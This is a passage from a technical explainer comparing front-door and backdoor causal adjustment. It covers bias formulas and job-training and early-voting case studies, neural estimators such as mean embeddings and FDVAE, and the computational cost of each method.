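Researchers usually have reason to doubt both the back-door and the front-door conditions. *Front-door Versus Back-door Adjustment with Unmeasured Confounding* (Glynn and Kashin, 2013) compares the biases that result when these conditions fail, for programmes such as job training. As before, X is signing up, M is enrolling and Y is later earnings. Nobody can enrol without signing up, and the aim is to estimate how signing up affected the earnings of those who did.

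Both methods subtract the average earnings of a comparison group from the average earnings of everyone who signed up, matching the two groups on recorded characteristics. Backdoor adjustment uses people who never signed up as the comparison group, while front-door adjustment uses dropouts, who signed up but did not enrol.

Suppose one characteristic U, such as diligence, is unrecorded and is either present or absent. If the relationships are the same in every recorded group, the biases are

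backdoor: e × [P(U = 1 | X = 1) − P(U = 1 | X = 0)]

front-door: e × [P(U = 1 | X = 1) − P(U = 1 | X = 1, M = 0)] − s

Here e is the effect of diligence on earnings, and s is the effect of signing up on the dropouts. If signing up has no effect on people who never enrol, s is zero, and the better method is the one whose comparison group is closer in diligence to the people who signed up. A researcher can judge this without knowing how much diligence affects earnings.

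For example, suppose diligence adds $4,000 to earnings, and 60% of people who sign up are diligent, compared with 50% of dropouts and 40% of people who never sign up. The backdoor bias is then $800 and the front-door bias is $400. If signing up also raised dropouts' earnings by $1,500, perhaps by putting them in touch with employers, the front-door bias would be −$1,100, and backdoor adjustment would be the better choice.

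In *Front-Door Adjustment*, a lecture on these formulas, Fosse (2016) remarked that it is unclear how strong the assumption of a yes-or-no U is. In reality, the groups may differ in several characteristics that work in opposite directions.

The National JTPA Study, an evaluation of job training in the United States, made it possible to check both methods because it included a randomised experiment, which supplies a benchmark, and a separate group of eligible people who did not take part. Among adult men who had signed up and been accepted, 42.7% did not enrol. Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, applied both adjustments to men who were or had been married, using several sets of recorded characteristics.

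Front-door adjustment came closer to the benchmark than backdoor adjustment with every set of variables. The backdoor estimates were too low when the researchers adjusted for combinations of age, race and location, and too high once they added earlier earnings. The front-door estimates changed little and were always slightly too high. Glynn and Kashin had expected overestimates, because men who turn up for training are probably more diligent than men who do not.

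Gupta and colleagues reanalysed the study and put the benchmark at $863. The variance and total error they reported for front-door adjustment imply a bias of about $185 and a standard error of about $200. When they also used the recorded characteristics, in an estimator close to the conditional front-door formula, the implied bias fell to about $40. The standard error stayed at about $200, so most of the remaining error was random.

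The front-door estimates needed data only on people who had signed up. Glynn and Kashin concluded that, for programmes of this kind, recording who enrols may be more important than following a control group.

Front-door adjustment did well in this one study because the dropouts happened to be a good comparison group. In their second application, Glynn and Kashin estimated how much early voting in Florida raised turnout in 2008 among people who had voted early in 2006. M was whether a person voted early in 2008. This time, the front-door estimates were implausibly large.

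A likely reason is that everyone who voted early in 2008 was by definition a voter, while the comparison group, made up only of people who had not voted early, included every non-voter. The mediator therefore included part of the outcome, much as a chain of thought does when it ends by stating the answer.

Glynn and Kashin corrected for this by subtracting the front-door estimate for people whom early voting should not have affected, such as those who had voted by post in 2006. They then found small positive effects on turnout. The correction assumes that the bias, scaled by the share who voted early, is the same in both groups.

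### Estimation with images and other large variables

Summing either formula is easy when every variable has only a few values. When a variable is an image or a long list of numbers, it has too many possible values to sum over. The usual alternative is to model the probability density, which describes how likely each value is, but this becomes impractical in many dimensions.

Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, avoid estimating densities by using a prediction model that is easy to average. One network turns the input into a list of features, and another does the same for the confounder or mediator. The model multiplies every feature in the first list by every feature in the second, then adds up the products with learned weights to make its prediction.

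If one list stays fixed, this prediction is linear in the other, so the average of the predictions equals the prediction from the average features. The two adjustments then work as follows:

- For backdoor adjustment, average the confounder's features over the training data and combine them with the features of the current input.
- For front-door adjustment, average the input's features over the training data. Then train a third network to predict the mediator's features from the input, and combine its output for the current input with that average.

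The smoking example shows why this works. The risks for the four combinations of smoking and tar fit the equation

risk = 0.18 + 0.24X + 0.40M.

To find the risk if everyone smoked, front-door adjustment replaces X with its population average, 0.5, and M with its average among smokers, 0.9. The result is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.66, the same as the full sum.

This way of moving the average is exact because Xu and Gretton's final step is linear, whereas NWGM is an approximation. A linear step suits numerical outcomes best. A classifier could use it to predict a 0 or 1 for each label, but the predictions could fall below 0 or above 1.

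Unlike systems with a confounder dictionary, this method trains its networks on recorded values of the confounder or mediator, so it can't be used when the data include neither.

Xu and Gretton first tested backdoor adjustment on 1,000 partly simulated datasets based on the same trial of home visits. Their method's average error was 0.117, compared with 0.166 for a version with fixed features and 0.110 for the best competing method, a network called RieszNet.

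The second test used 4,096-pixel images of simple shapes as input, and the outcome depended on the pixels and two hidden confounders. For backdoor adjustment, the new method had the lowest error of those tested. For front-door adjustment, where the mediator was a single number, it did better than the fixed-feature version, the only other method tested. The new method was not tested on text.

The image test had very little overlap. The recorded confounder values determined where the shape appeared, so each image almost completely revealed them. The mediator was a weighted sum of the pixels plus a little noise, so the image nearly determined the mediator too. The networks must have extrapolated successfully to combinations that were almost absent from the data, probably because the outcomes followed simple formulas. A researcher working with natural photographs and human labels would have no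 true answer to check such an extrapolation against.

The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that every combination of the variables' values can occur. If the variables have a few discrete values, the error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. With two continuous variables, it takes 256 times as much, and for an image of thousands of pixels the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound.

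### Estimators that avoid the mediator's density

*Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) addresses the same difficulty for a yes-or-no input with one or more mediators. It starts from an estimator by Fulcher and colleagues, which computes the front-door formula and then corrects for errors in the fitted models. With unlimited data, that estimator gives the right answer if either the mediator model is correct or the outcome and input models are both correct. It uses the mediator's density in two places, and Guo and colleagues replace the density in both.

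Front-door adjustment includes an average over mediator values, which a regression can estimate without a model of how the mediator is distributed. The mediator can therefore consist of many variables. In the smoking example, this method first assigns each person the risk for their tar status, averaged over smoking habits, which is 0.70 with tar and 0.30 without. An ordinary regression of these numbers on smoking then gives an average of 0.66 among smokers.

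The other is a ratio that shows how much more likely a mediator value is under one input than under another. By Bayes' rule,

P(m | x) / P(m | x') = [P(x | m) / P(x' | m)] × [P(x') / P(x)].

The right-hand side needs only the overall frequency of each input and a classifier that predicts the input from the mediator. Among people with tar, 90% are smokers, and half the population smokes. The ratio for tar is therefore 9, which matches 0.9/0.1.

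Precision also falls when this ratio is large. If 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers had tar, the ratio would be 99, and the correction would give each non-smoker with tar 99 times the usual weight. A few unusual people could then determine the result.

Some of the new estimators use targeted learning, which adjusts the fitted models instead of adding a correction at the end. This keeps an estimated probability between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier method's estimates can fall outside that range. Because these estimators are restricted to yes-or-no inputs, they could measure the effect of one cue in a prompt or photograph, but not of the whole prompt or photograph.

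### A mediator learned from proxies

*Causal Effect Estimation with Variational AutoEncoder and the Front Door Criterion* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced FDVAE, which tries to reconstruct an unmeasured mediator from its proxies, such as medical tests that reflect tar in the lungs. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and rebuild the data from them. Those numbers then serve as the mediator in the front-door formula.

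Learning the mediator from proxies adds assumptions to the usual three front-door conditions. A valid mediator must exist, the proxies must contain enough information about it, and the network must separate it from everything else they reflect. In FDVAE's diagram, the proxies also reflect other causes of the input and outcome. If the network mixes these causes into the learned mediator, it could violate the front-door conditions even if the true mediator meets them. The network also receives the outcome during training, so the learned mediator may contain information about the outcome that the true one lacks.

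In Xu and colleagues' tests of FDVAE on simulated data, the learned mediator correlated with the true one at about 0.99 or higher, but the estimated effects were still off by about 8% to 13%, depending on how many variables made up the true mediator. Backdoor methods were off by nearly 120% when their adjustment variables included proxies of the mediator, which the backdoor criterion forbids. With those proxies removed, most were still off by about 30% because the hidden confounder remained.

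The researchers then varied the strength of the hidden confounder. When there was none, most of the backdoor methods had almost no bias, while FDVAE was still off by about 10%. They attributed this error to the limits of what the autoencoder can learn. Reconstructing the mediator therefore adds error even when the diagram is correct, so it is worth doing only if hidden confounding would cause a larger error.

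FDVAE's estimates on three real datasets fell within ranges from earlier research, but those ranges were too wide to be a demanding test. In a study of proteins in cells, for instance, any estimate from 0.05 to 3.23 would have passed.

### Networks that use both adjustments

*Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* applies both adjustments to an agent that follows written directions through a building. The system divides each panoramic view into 36 smaller images. Its backdoor part treats references to rooms as observed confounders, and a separate front-door part is meant to handle unobservable ones. The backdoor part adjusts the network's internal features instead of its final outputs, so the formula no longer guarantees anything about the agent's choice of route.

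If a system uses both adjustments, an overall improvement doesn't show which one helped. Researchers would need to compare versions with neither adjustment, each alone, and both. If each alone raised the success rate by 2 points and the two together raised it by only 2.5, their gains would mostly overlap. That would be surprising if one removed observed confounding and the other removed unobserved confounding, but not if both simply gave the network more capacity.

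The comparison therefore also needs an ordinary module of the same size. Causal Graph Routing, which runs both adjustments side by side, lacks these comparisons, so its results cannot distinguish the effects of the two adjustments.

### Counting passes through the network

An exact backdoor sum requires K runs of the network per prediction, one for each of the confounder's K values. An exact front-door sum requires J × N runs per prediction, one for each pairing of the mediator's J values with the N inputs that represent the population.

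Backdoor adjustment takes 80 passes through the model if the dictionary has 80 entries. Front-door adjustment with 8 chains of thought and 1,000 training questions takes 8,000 responses from a language model, or 80,000 if estimating each probability takes ten responses. Causal Prompting needs only 120 responses because it replaces the average over inputs with a few retrieved examples.

Two shortcuts reduce computation without changing the result. If the confounder enters only at the final layer, as in VC R-CNN, the rest of the network runs once and only that layer repeats for each confounder value. In front-door adjustment, the inner average over x' does not depend on the current input, so a program can compute it once for each mediator value and store it. This helps only if the same mediator values occur again, as they do for tar but almost never do for image features or full chains of thought.

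Random sampling usually saves far more computation. For backdoor adjustment, a program can draw confounder values from P(z) and average the predictions. For front-door adjustment, it can draw pairs, with m from P(m | x) and x' from P(x'). In both cases, because each prediction is a probability, the standard error of an average over 100 independent draws is at most 0.05, however many values or pairs exist. Mao and colleagues took this approach with 2,560 combinations per image, though only part of their network had to process each one.

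The NWGM approximation needs about one pass for either adjustment, but more computing cannot reduce its error. That error was 0.18 in the earlier example with scores of 4 and −2, where an average over 100 random draws would typically be off by about 0.04. Xu and Gretton's method also needs about one pass once its averages are stored, and it doesn't have this approximation error.

| | Backdoor adjustment | Front-door adjustment |
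|---|---|---|
| What must be measured | The input, the outcome and enough confounders to block every backdoor path | The input, the outcome and the mediator |
| What must be assumed | No backdoor path remains open, and the confounders are not effects of the input | The mediator carries the whole effect, and no hidden factor confounds it with the input or the outcome |
| Where overlap is needed | Between the input and the confounder | Between the input and the mediator |
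| What is computed | Σ_z P(Y \| X, z) P(z) | Σ_m P(m \| X) Σ_x' P(Y \| m, x') P(x') |
| Passes per prediction | K exactly, about 100 by sampling, about 1 with NWGM | J × N exactly, about 100 by sampling, about 1 with NWGM |
| When precision is worst | The confounder almost determines the input | The input almost determines the mediator |
| Typical failure in neural models | Nothing ties the dictionary entries to the confounder's real values | The input fixes the features, or the written reasoning is biased or bypassed |
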